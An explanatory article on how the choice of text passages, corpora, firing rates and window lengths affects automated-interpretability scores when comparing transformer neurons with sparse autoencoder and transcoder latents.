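# How the choice of text passages affects comparisons of neuron and sparse-dictionary interpretability

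## How language models explain and score neurons and dictionary latents

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what makes a small part of another language model active. The description might be "names of months" or "closing brackets in computer code". To test it, researchers give the description to a language model that has no other information about the part and ask it to predict where the part is active in further text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons, which are built into the network. Researchers have since applied it widely to latents, which a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to extract from the first. Much of the evidence on whether latents are easier to understand than neurons comes from this method. Each description and each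 test uses only a few short passages from a corpus of millions of words.

### Neurons, and why many have no single meaning

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which transforms each token's vector separately. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the vector that enters the MLP and $\mathbf{y}$ for the vector that leaves it. Then

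$$h_i = \phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each $i$ is a neuron and $h_i$ is its activation. The vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron adds to the output, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The number of neurons $n$ is typically four times the width of the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025).

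Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, consider MLP neurons more likely to represent meaningful features than coordinates of the residual stream, because the activation function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no comparable operation that singles out one set of axes.

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer model and found a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or mix of neurons. This is possible because a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another,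 but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts interfere when they occur together, but this does little harm as long as each is rare. A neuron that belongs to many mixes fires for all of the corresponding concepts.

Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks so sparse that superposition could not arise, and the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss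 is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The lower loss means training favors the neuron with two meanings. So rare firing does not by itself give a neuron a single meaning, which matters when a study makes neurons sparse by zeroing all but the most active ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts lie along directions that do not coincide with neurons, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train on recorded activation vectors $\mathbf{z}$ of the model under study. It has an encoder, which computes the latents $f_j$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

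$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j\cdot(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{b}_d) + \beta_j\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Training minimises $\lVert\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_j f_j$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity so that only a few latents are non-zero at any token. Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest latents. The full set of latents is a dictionary, and it usually has more entries than the vector has coordinates. Bricken and colleagues took $\mathbf{z}$ to be the activations of 512 neurons and decomposed it into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, and the autoencoders that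 Ye and colleagues tested decompose the MLP's output.

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}$ from its input $\mathbf{x}$. An autoencoder is given the vector it must reproduce and only needs to find a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder, as *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out, must approximate the nonlinear map from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{y}$. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, consider this an advantage because the transcoder models what the MLP does, not merely what its activations look like. A transcoder latent is also the closest learned counterpart of a neuron, because both compute one number from $\mathbf{x}$ and add a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to $\mathbf{y}$.

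For automated interpretability, neurons and latents are both units. Each yields one number per token, and the goal is to explain what determines that number.

### One unit's way through the pipeline

A hypothetical unit fires on the verb "fell". On a scale from 0 to 10, its activation is 8 or 9 in reports on share prices, about 3 in passages where a temperature or water level fell, and 0 where someone fell asleep.

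Researchers begin by running the model over a corpus and recording the unit's activation at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded activations over 10 million tokens, in sequences of 256. For each unit, they showed the explainer, the language model that writes the description, 40 windows of 32 consecutive tokens taken from places where the unit fired. The prompt marked the active tokens and listed how strongly each one activated the unit. Several later studies use this open-source pipeline.

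For the invented unit, the explanation depends heavily on which windows the explainer receives. If they all come from the unit's strongest activations, the explainer receives only market reports and might well write "the verb 'fell' in news about share prices". With windows from the whole range of activation strengths, it might write "the verb 'fell', said of a quantity that goes down". Both are sensible summaries of the windows provided.

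The scorer, a language model, then receives the description and other windows without their recorded activations. The score measures how well its answers match those activations. Paulo and colleagues tested most of their descriptions on 100 activating and 100 non-activating windows. Cost limits samples to about this size or much smaller. They estimate that simulation, the older scoring method, uses about 105,000 input tokens for 100 windows of a single latent. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, simulation would cost $3,600 for 100,000 latents, compared with about $590 for detection, a yes-or-no method.

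### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out as a single sum over the pooled tokens of all test windows:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

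A value of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the unit's activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Multiplying all predictions by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the value, so the scorer has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale.

In the window "Shares fell sharply on Monday", the unit's true activations are 0, 8, 2, 0, 0. A scorer working from the share-price description predicts 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, which gives a correlation of 0.95. In a second window, "Temperatures fell again last night", the unit reaches 3 on "fell", but the scorer, relying on the same description, predicts zero throughout. The correlation over all ten tokens is still 0.90, because missing a weak activation entirely lowers it very little.

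Detection treats the same mistake more harshly. The scorer reads whole windows and says of each whether the unit fires anywhere in it. With the same description, the answers might be these:

| Window | Does the unit fire? | Scorer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the airline fell on Friday | yes | yes | right |
| The bank's stock fell by a tenth | yes | yes | right |
| The index fell for a third day | yes | yes | right |
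| Temperatures fell again last night | yes | no | wrong (missed firing) |
| Analysts expect the shares to recover | no | yes | wrong (false alarm) |
| Boil the rice for ten minutes | no | no | right |

Four of the six answers are correct, an accuracy of about 0.67. Many studies instead report balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on activating and non-activating windows, which here is (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625. Random guessing would average 0.5 on this measure. Both measures count weak and strong activations equally.

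Fuzzing again tests the description on individual tokens. The scorer receives windows in which some tokens are marked and judges whether the marks fit the description. In the airline sentence, it should accept a mark on "fell" and reject one on "airline". Pipelines differ in where they put the wrong marks. In a July 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI put them on inactive tokens within activating windows, while the stored runs that Chen examined have them in non-activating windows. The second test is easier in one respect, because the scorer can reject the whole passage without locating anything in it.

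Simulation, fuzzing and detection scores can differ for the same description. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" has a fuzzing score of 0.9 but a detection score of 0.43. The description picks out the right words when they are marked, but nearly every passage contains a verb that fits it. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and only 0.44 with detection scores.

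### How often units fire

The firing rate of a unit is the fraction of a corpus's tokens at which its activation counts as active, usually meaning above zero. The average rate over a dictionary is the number of latents active at a typical token divided by the total number of latents. In the largest dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, between 30 and 66 are active at a time, depending on the layer, so the average latent fires on 0.02 to 0.05 per cent of tokens. For dictionaries of 16,000 latents, the average is 0.2 to 0.45 per cent. Individual latents vary widely. About 30 per cent of those in the larger dictionaries fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, a rate of 0.002 per cent or less, and about 15 per cent never fired.

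Neurons are denser, though how much denser depends on the model. In ReLU transformers the average rate is about a few per cent. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) tracked the share of non-zero MLP activations in one such model, T5-Base, during training. The rate also varies greatly between layers. Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens through OPT, a family of ReLU models. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never fired, while the second half of the network had essentially no such neurons.

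Many recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two terms and can be negative. Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active when its activation is positive, which would happen at half of all tokens if the signs of the two terms were balanced and independent. *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behaviour in LLMs* (2024) counts any non-zero activation. The two definitions give the same rate under ReLU, but the second gives a much higher rate for smooth activation functions, which rarely return exactly zero. Overall, neurons tend to fire between ten and a few thousand times as often as latents.

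### Where sampling can mislead a comparison

A score depends on the unit, the description, the corpus, the sample of text used to write the description and the sample used to test it. If the scorer in the detection example had received the other description, "said of a quantity that goes down", it would probably have got all six windows right, and the score would have risen from 0.625 to 1 with no change in the unit. A test made up only of market reports and recipes would have hidden this difference. Two studies can therefore report different scores without disagreeing about the units. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to description-based scores for much the same reason, that they are hard to separate from the way the descriptions were generated and tested.

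*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which compared several kinds of autoencoder but included no neurons, redrew the activating examples for the same latents from the same corpus and measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents. These differences accounted for essentially none of the variation in simulation scores in either model tested, and for 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7 per cent in the other. Average scores stayed fairly steady. This makes it hard to rank individual latents, but it matters less for comparing neurons with dictionaries, because such a comparison averages over hundreds of units and the random variation from drawing examples mostly cancels. A systematic difference in how windows reach the explainer or the scorer does not cancel, and it can enter a comparison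 in two ways.

One problem is that studies use different passages and scoring methods. Cunningham and colleagues showed the explainer five of the most strongly activating 64-token fragments and computed simulation scores on ten more. Paulo and colleagues showed it 40 windows of 32 tokens and scored explanations mainly by detection and fuzzing on 200 windows. Comparing a neuron's score from one study with a latent's score from the other would therefore reveal almost nothing about which is more interpretable. Both kinds of unit should be put through the same pipeline.

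A single pipeline can still treat neurons and dictionary latents unequally, because the same rule selects different things from sparse and dense units. Suppose the explainer sees a unit's 20 strongest activations in 10 million tokens. For a latent that fires 200 times, those are the top tenth of its activations. A neuron that fires on 3 per cent of tokens fires 300,000 times, so its 20 strongest activations are the top 0.007 per cent and may look nothing like the rest. Random test passages can instead put the latent at a disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues scored each unit on ten fragments totalling 640 tokens, and 640 random tokens would contain about 19 firings of the neuron and almost certainly none of the latent. For this reason, they expected their random-only scores to understate how well sparse units do.

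## The text collection in which activations are recorded

Every window that an explainer or scorer reads comes from the text over which researchers recorded activations. A unit that responds to legal Latin will look dead in a collection of recipes, whatever rule picks the windows. Studies often describe the choice of collection in a single line, but it can affect neurons and latents differently, because latents also depend on the text used to train the sparse dictionary.

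### Three corpora

The model's training text shapes both neurons and latents. The dictionary's training text supplies the activation vectors from which the autoencoder or transcoder learns, and it influences which concepts get their own latent. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on this text. The explanation text is the text on which researchers later record each unit's activations. A mismatch between the explanation text and the model's training text can affect both kinds of unit, while a mismatch with the dictionary's training text can affect only the latents.

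These texts often differ in practice. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on RedPajama-v2, a mix similar to the training data of the first Llama model. They had trained their own dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection, but their dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B came from Google DeepMind, which had used other text. An example command in the instructions for their software library, EleutherAI's *delphi* (2024), explains latents of the small model Pythia-160M. By default, the command takes its text from a collection named after a different model, SmolLM2, although Pythia was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte mixture of smaller datasets. The mismatch can also be slight, as on one page for Pythia-70M on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays latents and their explanations. The page lists a deduplicated Pile as the dictionary's training text, but its examples come from about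 4.2 million tokens of another version of the Pile that omits the copyrighted parts.

The gap is wider for chat models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, report that the team built its public dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 by running the model on ordinary pretraining text, formatted as if a user had typed it, with none of the model's own replies. If someone explains units of that model using real conversations, the text resembles what the neurons were trained on but differs from what the latents were trained on.

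### Latents that stay silent

Paulo and colleagues measured what share of a dictionary's features fire on a given corpus. They counted firings over 10 million tokens for two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, and for the larger one they also varied the text and the length of the input sequences. The percentages are averages over layers.

| Latents in dictionary | Text | Tokens per sequence | Fired fewer than 200 times | Never fired |
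|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | not reported | 5% |
| 131,000 | the Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | not reported |

Paulo and colleagues consider the Pile a closer match to the text used to train these dictionaries. At least 14 per cent of the larger dictionary's latents, or some 18,000 per layer, activate on the Pile but would have looked dead on RedPajama-v2. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends partly on the corpus.

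Many of these silent latents do respond to something in RedPajama-v2, but not in 256-token sequences, so a lack of relevant subjects can't explain all of the silence. Longer sequences, which match the 1,024 tokens used in training the dictionary, also cut the silent share from 15 to 5 per cent. Since the Pile revives at least 14 of the 15 percentage points and longer sequences revive at least 10, at least 9 points must be latents that either change would revive.

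The larger dictionary has far more rarely firing latents than the smaller one, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that it learned more latents specific to its training data. That may well be right, but the difference between the two sizes is weak evidence for it. Latents in the larger dictionary fire far less often on average, so more of them would fall below a fixed threshold of 200 firings on any corpus, including the dictionary's own training text. The comparison between RedPajama-v2 and the Pile is cleaner because it uses the same dictionary for both.

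This problem rarely affects neurons. A neuron that normally fires on 3 per cent of tokens would fall below 200 firings only if a poorly matched corpus cut its rate more than a thousandfold. The permanently silent neurons in the early layers of the OPT models are an exception.

### Why the scores hardly move

Despite those counts, explanation scores do not depend heavily on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74 for latents of the larger dictionary in their standard setup, which uses RedPajama-v2, and 0.76 when they change the corpus. This difference of 0.02 is small compared with the spread across latents, half of which score between 0.63 and 0.85 in the standard setup. They conclude that it matters little whether the explanation text is the dictionary's own training text.

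Both findings can hold because a latent needs a minimum number of firings to get a score. The main test uses 100 activating windows, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and the explainer uses another 40. A latent that fires twelve times in 10 million tokens cannot supply these 140 windows. Paulo and colleagues state a cut-off of 200 firings only for a separate experiment, in which they alter latents and observe the model's output, but the main test also implies a minimum. The latents most affected by a mismatched corpus therefore drop out before scoring, and the median covers only those that remain.

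The median also changes little when latents enter or leave the scored group. Suppose that 70 of every 100 latents qualify on RedPajama-v2 and 85 on the Pile, and that the 15 additional latents all score worse than every one of the 70. The median of the 85 then falls at the 40th percentile of the original 70, which is a score of about 0.70 based on the quartiles above, compared with the original median of 0.74. Even in this extreme case, the additional latents would lower the median by only about 0.04, so a nearly constant median is little evidence of how they score.

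One could instead give every unscored latent 0.5, the score of random guessing. Treating the medians as averages, the larger dictionary would then score roughly 0.67 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.72 on the Pile, a gap two to three times as wide as the published one. This convention is harsh, since a latent without enough examples, such as one for a rare surname, may be easy to explain once someone finds them. But leaving such latents out is also a convention, and it removes up to 30 per cent of a dictionary and almost none of the neurons in a typical layer.

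Whether that is unfair depends on what the comparison is for. On RedPajama-v2, half of the latents below the cut-off never fire. The other half, about 20,000 latents with fewer than 200 firings each, contribute under 4 million of the dictionary's total of at least 300 million firings. The filter therefore removes about 1 per cent of the dictionary's activity but 30 per cent of its latents. The first figure matters when measuring how well explanations cover what is active in ordinary text, and the second when measuring what share of the latents people can understand. Studies that average over latents are closer to measuring the second, and they should report how many latents they dropped.

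Smith and colleagues weight each latent's score by how often the latent fires, which removes most of this difficulty but makes the weights depend on the corpus. A latent that fires often in conversations counts for more when the explanation text is chat, so a dictionary's average score can change even if every individual score stays the same. Smith and colleagues call explanation scores hard to interpret because of their "high dataset dependence", which seems at odds with the small difference that Paulo and colleagues found. However, the two teams used different averages and different text, and chat is much further from pretraining data than RedPajama-v2 is from the Pile.

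### One unit, several apparent meanings

A unit can also fire often in two corpora and seem to represent something different in each. The hypothetical unit for "fell" would have its strongest activations in windows about share prices in a financial newswire, and in windows about temperatures and river levels in a collection of weather reports. An explainer given only one of these collections would write a coherent description, and nothing in the collection would show that the description was too narrow.

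*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) studied this effect in BERT, an early and widely used language model. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, the question-answering dataset QNLI, Wikipedia, and books. For each unit, annotators looked at the sentences in each dataset that activated it most and noted any pattern those sentences shared. The patterns were often clear within a dataset but unrelated between datasets. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit, whereas a unit with one stable meaning would have had one.

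Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. Common text collections cover only narrow subsets of the sentences possible in English, and BERT's vectors have geometric properties that make spurious patterns likely. Sentences with similar content tend to lie close together, so the sentences farthest out along almost any direction will often be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction as a whole doesn't represent anything so simple. The effect appeared for linear combinations of units as well as for single units, which matters for dictionaries because a latent's encoder also takes a linear combination of coordinates. Finding a better direction may reduce the illusion, but looking at the top examples from one corpus wouldn't show whether it has.

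It is less clear how far the numbers generalize. The units in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence. They were not MLP neurons, and no activation function acts on them individually. The study also used only the highest activations, where the effect of a narrow corpus is most visible.

A mixed corpus is the obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less exposed to the illusion, partly because it studies neurons that promote a particular next token and partly because it uses the Pile. For the neurons it examined, the top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. Any study could easily run this check, which catches units whose examples all come from one component, such as patents. However, a pattern that holds in two components may not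 hold in a third, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could peak only in natural-language text.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2 dictionaries for latents that track whether a question is answerable and tested them on a range of datasets. Performance outside the original domain was inconsistent across latents. A LessWrong post, *low resourced languages get jailbroken more can saes explain*, reports a smaller observation about one latent in Gemma 2 2B. The latent predicted that the model would refuse a request in English, but in Japanese stronger activation went with fewer refusals. A single latent is weak evidence, particularly if it was chosen for its English result, but an explainer given only English text could not have found the reversal.

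### Dictionaries trained on web text and on chat

So far the latents were fixed and only the explanation text varied, but changing the dictionary's training text changes the latents themselves. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used text from the Pile and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers then ran both autoencoders on both kinds of text.

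| Dictionary's training text | Tested on | Latents active per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| the Pile | chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| the Pile | the Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| chat | the Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

Each dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately on the other kind of text than on the kind it was trained on, and it uses about a fifth to a quarter more latents. Because this happens in both directions, it cannot be explained by one kind of text being harder. For an interpretability study, the extra firings may be a bigger problem than the less accurate reconstruction. They presumably include latents that stand in for a concept the dictionary lacks, and such firings would look like noise to an explainer. A neuron's activations on the same text would not depend on which dictionary the researchers had trained.

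Kissane and colleagues also studied a direction associated with refusing, which they computed by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones. A single latent in the chat dictionary approximated this direction so well that it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better. For the three most important latents in each dictionary, they read the examples on which the latent fired most strongly, taken from about 4 million tokens of chat for both dictionaries. In the chat dictionary, two of the latents fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile dictionary, one often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, one fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and one fired at the end of harmless instructions.

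In the dictionary trained on the Pile, the latent closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and Kissane and colleagues describe it as a coarse latent for mentions of harm. They suggest this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary of limited size gains little from a separate latent for harmful instructions. A study comparing neurons with a dictionary for this layer would examine different latents, and might reach a different conclusion, depending on which dictionary it used.

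The comparison uses one dictionary per corpus. The post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes that the random starting values of training also change which latents a dictionary learns, so some of the difference between the two lists of latents could be chance. Kissane and colleagues trained a second pair on the version of the model before chat training, and the dictionary trained on chat data again reconstructed the refusal direction better. That dictionary also outperformed the Pile dictionary trained on the chat model. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the refusal result, though the model is small and chat data should help with refusal in particular. Smith and colleagues later got a similar improvement on a harmful-intent task by training Gemma 2 dictionaries on conversations, either from scratch or briefly after the original training.

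### Text written to order

Researchers can have suitable passages written instead of searching a corpus for them. This idea predates sparse dictionaries. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes earlier work that fed models artificial word sequences and looked for a theme among those that activated a neuron most. Such sequences may not resemble anything people write, so it is hard to know whether a strong response to one matters. Language models can now produce natural text to a specification.

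Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a latent fires on text similar to the text that activates it. They searched 2 million tokens for places where each latent fires and extracted snippets containing the active token and the ten tokens on either side. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and had it write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of these new texts on which it fires.

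Tian and colleagues left descriptions of the latent out of the procedure. With one included, a failure could come from either a bad description or a latent that doesn't fire where it should. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Most latents had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. Sensitivity was also lower in wider dictionaries for seven other families of autoencoder. Some latents had low sensitivity despite good explanation scores. Of 1,347 latents in one large dictionary that scored at least 0.9 on a standard explanation test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including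 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, does not fire where a more specific latent, such as one for algebra, fires instead.

A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real examples and texts written for other latents, without telling them which was which. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples, and rated only one of the 62 unrelated. This is good evidence that the latents do fail to activate on some relevant texts, at least among latents with high explanation scores, the only ones checked.

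Writing text to order still depends on a corpus, because the 15 snippets used as models are drawn from one. Tian and colleagues dropped latents with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, as well as latents that stopped activating on more than a tenth of their own snippets once the surrounding text was removed. In the smaller dictionaries these two filters removed 35 per cent of latents on average. For Gemma 2 they removed 51 per cent at a width of 65,000 and 79 per cent at a million. The decline with width therefore compares about half the latents in one dictionary with about a fifth of those in the other. It persists when they control for firing rate, but nobody knows how the excluded latents, including those that depend on longer context, would have done.

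The generated texts also stay close to whatever the snippets have in common. If all 15 snippets for the unit on "fell" are market reports, GPT-4.1-mini will write ten more market reports, the unit will fire on all of them, and its sensitivity will be 1, even though its weaker response to falling temperatures was never tested. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent that proposes several competing explanations and writes prompts designed to separate them, which could reveal such cases. On Gemma 2 models and on MLP neurons in transformers with mostly zero weights, this gave better explanations than a single pass over examples. The agent can test only the explanations it proposes, but these aren't limited to the topics of one collection.

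Tian and colleagues measured only latents and suggest measuring neurons next, using an activation threshold. The threshold would be essential if firing anywhere in a text counted as success. A neuron that fires on a random 3 per cent of tokens would fire in nearly half of all 20-token texts, and one that fires on a random half of tokens would fire in almost all of them.

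## Window length, token position and tokenization

Researchers cut the corpus twice before an explainer or scorer reads any of it. They first divide it into sequences, which the model under study processes separately. Each sequence is a recording context, and text outside it cannot affect a unit's activations within it. After recording the activations, they cut windows, often much shorter, from these sequences for the explainer and scorer.

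A short recording context changes the activations themselves, while a short window shown to the explainer can hide what caused them. Suppose an article contains the sentence "It fell again the next day, though by less than most people had expected", and only the opening, 150 tokens earlier, reveals that "it" is a bank's share price. If the model processes the whole article, the hypothetical unit from the earlier examples reaches 8 on "fell". In an almost identical sentence about a horse at a jumping event, it stays at 0. An explainer given 32 tokens around each "fell" could not distinguish the two cases, so the unit would look arbitrary. If the recording context had begun with the sentence itself, the model could not have distinguished them either. The explainer would then have all the text that the model had, but the data would not include the unit's response to distant text.

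### Contexts and windows in use

The early neuron work recorded activations over short passages and showed the explainer whole passages. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and gave the explainer complete excerpts, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Later pipelines often record over longer sequences and show only part of each one.

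| Pipeline | Recording context | Window shown | Earlier text that can affect the unit but lie outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 64 tokens | 64 tokens | none |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 64 tokens | 64 tokens | none |
| Paulo and colleagues | 256 tokens | 32 tokens | up to 224 tokens |

GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at a time, so the 64-token pipelines make units look simpler than they are in normal use. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline comes closer to normal use but shows the explainer less of the evidence.

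A dictionary also has its own training length, the length of the sequences researchers trained it on. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 64 for the dictionary behind one GPT-2 Small latent, but draws that latent's examples from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. Half the tokens in those prompts come later in the sequence than any the dictionary would have been trained on. Test sequences can also be shorter than the training length. When Paulo and colleagues tested Gemma dictionaries, many silent latents became active as the sequences went from 256 tokens to the training length of 1,024. Neurons have no separate training length, so such mismatches can put only latents at a disadvantage.

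### Units that depend on distant text

Some neurons do respond to text far outside a 32-token window. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. Six heads in this layer spread their attention widely, and how much they attend to a token depends only weakly on what the token is. Together they add roughly

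$$\sum_{i} p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

to the input of neuron $j$, where $p_i$ is the weight on position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is the contribution of the token $x_i$ found there. Gibson calculated these contributions from the model's weights and a single sample text. For neuron 704, tokens such as "UK", "favour" and "programme" push the input up, and tokens such as "color", "Texas" and "program" push it down. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

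Gibson did the calculation with "the" as the current token, halfway through the model's context. A 32-token window around "the" may well contain no word that differs between the two kinds of English. An explainer would then see the neuron active on some ordinary uses of "the" and inactive on others, for no visible reason. Other neurons in the layer respond in the same way to astronomy, religious writing or computer code.

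The formula approximates the true contribution of the six heads well, with a median correlation of 0.95 over 1,000 random web texts. However, it covers only part of each neuron's input, and Gibson chose the selection threshold to let at least 100 neurons pass, so the number found is not an estimate of how common such neurons are. Bills and colleagues also found context-sensitive neurons. The instructions for their code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, link to a list titled "Neurons sensitive to truncation".

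At the other extreme, some units would need a window of only one token. EleutherAI looked for such units among GPT-2 latents by selecting those whose top 80 per cent of activations fell on at most 20 different tokens. It then placed each of these tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the latent still fired. A substantial share of latents in the early layers passed this test.

Short windows may hurt neurons more than latents in the early layers of GPT-2, but neither Gibson nor EleutherAI applied the same test to both kinds of unit. Gibson searched for neurons that depend on context, while EleutherAI searched for latents that do not.

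A window cut from the middle of a sequence also doesn't show its position in the sequence, which matters for units that respond to position. EleutherAI found that fewer than 0.1 per cent of GPT-2 latents in any layer respond to position, too few to affect an average score.

### A test of window length

Paulo and colleagues tried three window lengths on latents from the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, which decomposes the residual stream. They computed fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. For the embedding score, a small model turns the description and each window into vectors, and the score measures how reliably activating windows lie closer to the description than non-activating windows do. The table gives medians over latents.

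| Window length | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 32 tokens, with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

They conclude that window length did not significantly change the scores. This is clearly right for fuzzing and detection between 16 and 32 tokens. The drop of 0.04 in detection at 64 tokens is small compared with the differences between latents, but it is about a quarter of the 0.15 gap between these latents and the best-scoring set of Gemma neurons in the same paper. An effect of this size could matter to the comparison if window length affected latents and neurons differently.

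Surprisingly, more context lowered the score. One possible reason is that the explainer had to search for a pattern in 2,560 tokens (40 windows of 64 tokens), twice the usual amount. If the scorer's windows also grew, the scorer would raise more false alarms, because a loose description, such as one that mentions linking verbs, fits something in almost any 64-token passage. The test cannot separate these effects from any benefit the explainer got from the extra context.

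The comparison of three window lengths also misses the units for which length should matter most. The longest window is a quarter of the recording context, so a latent that depends on a word 100 tokens back would look equally arbitrary at all three lengths. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such latents poorly and leave them for future work, because longer windows would require either fewer examples or a stronger and more expensive explainer. A small group of these latents would also barely change a median, as with the change of corpus.

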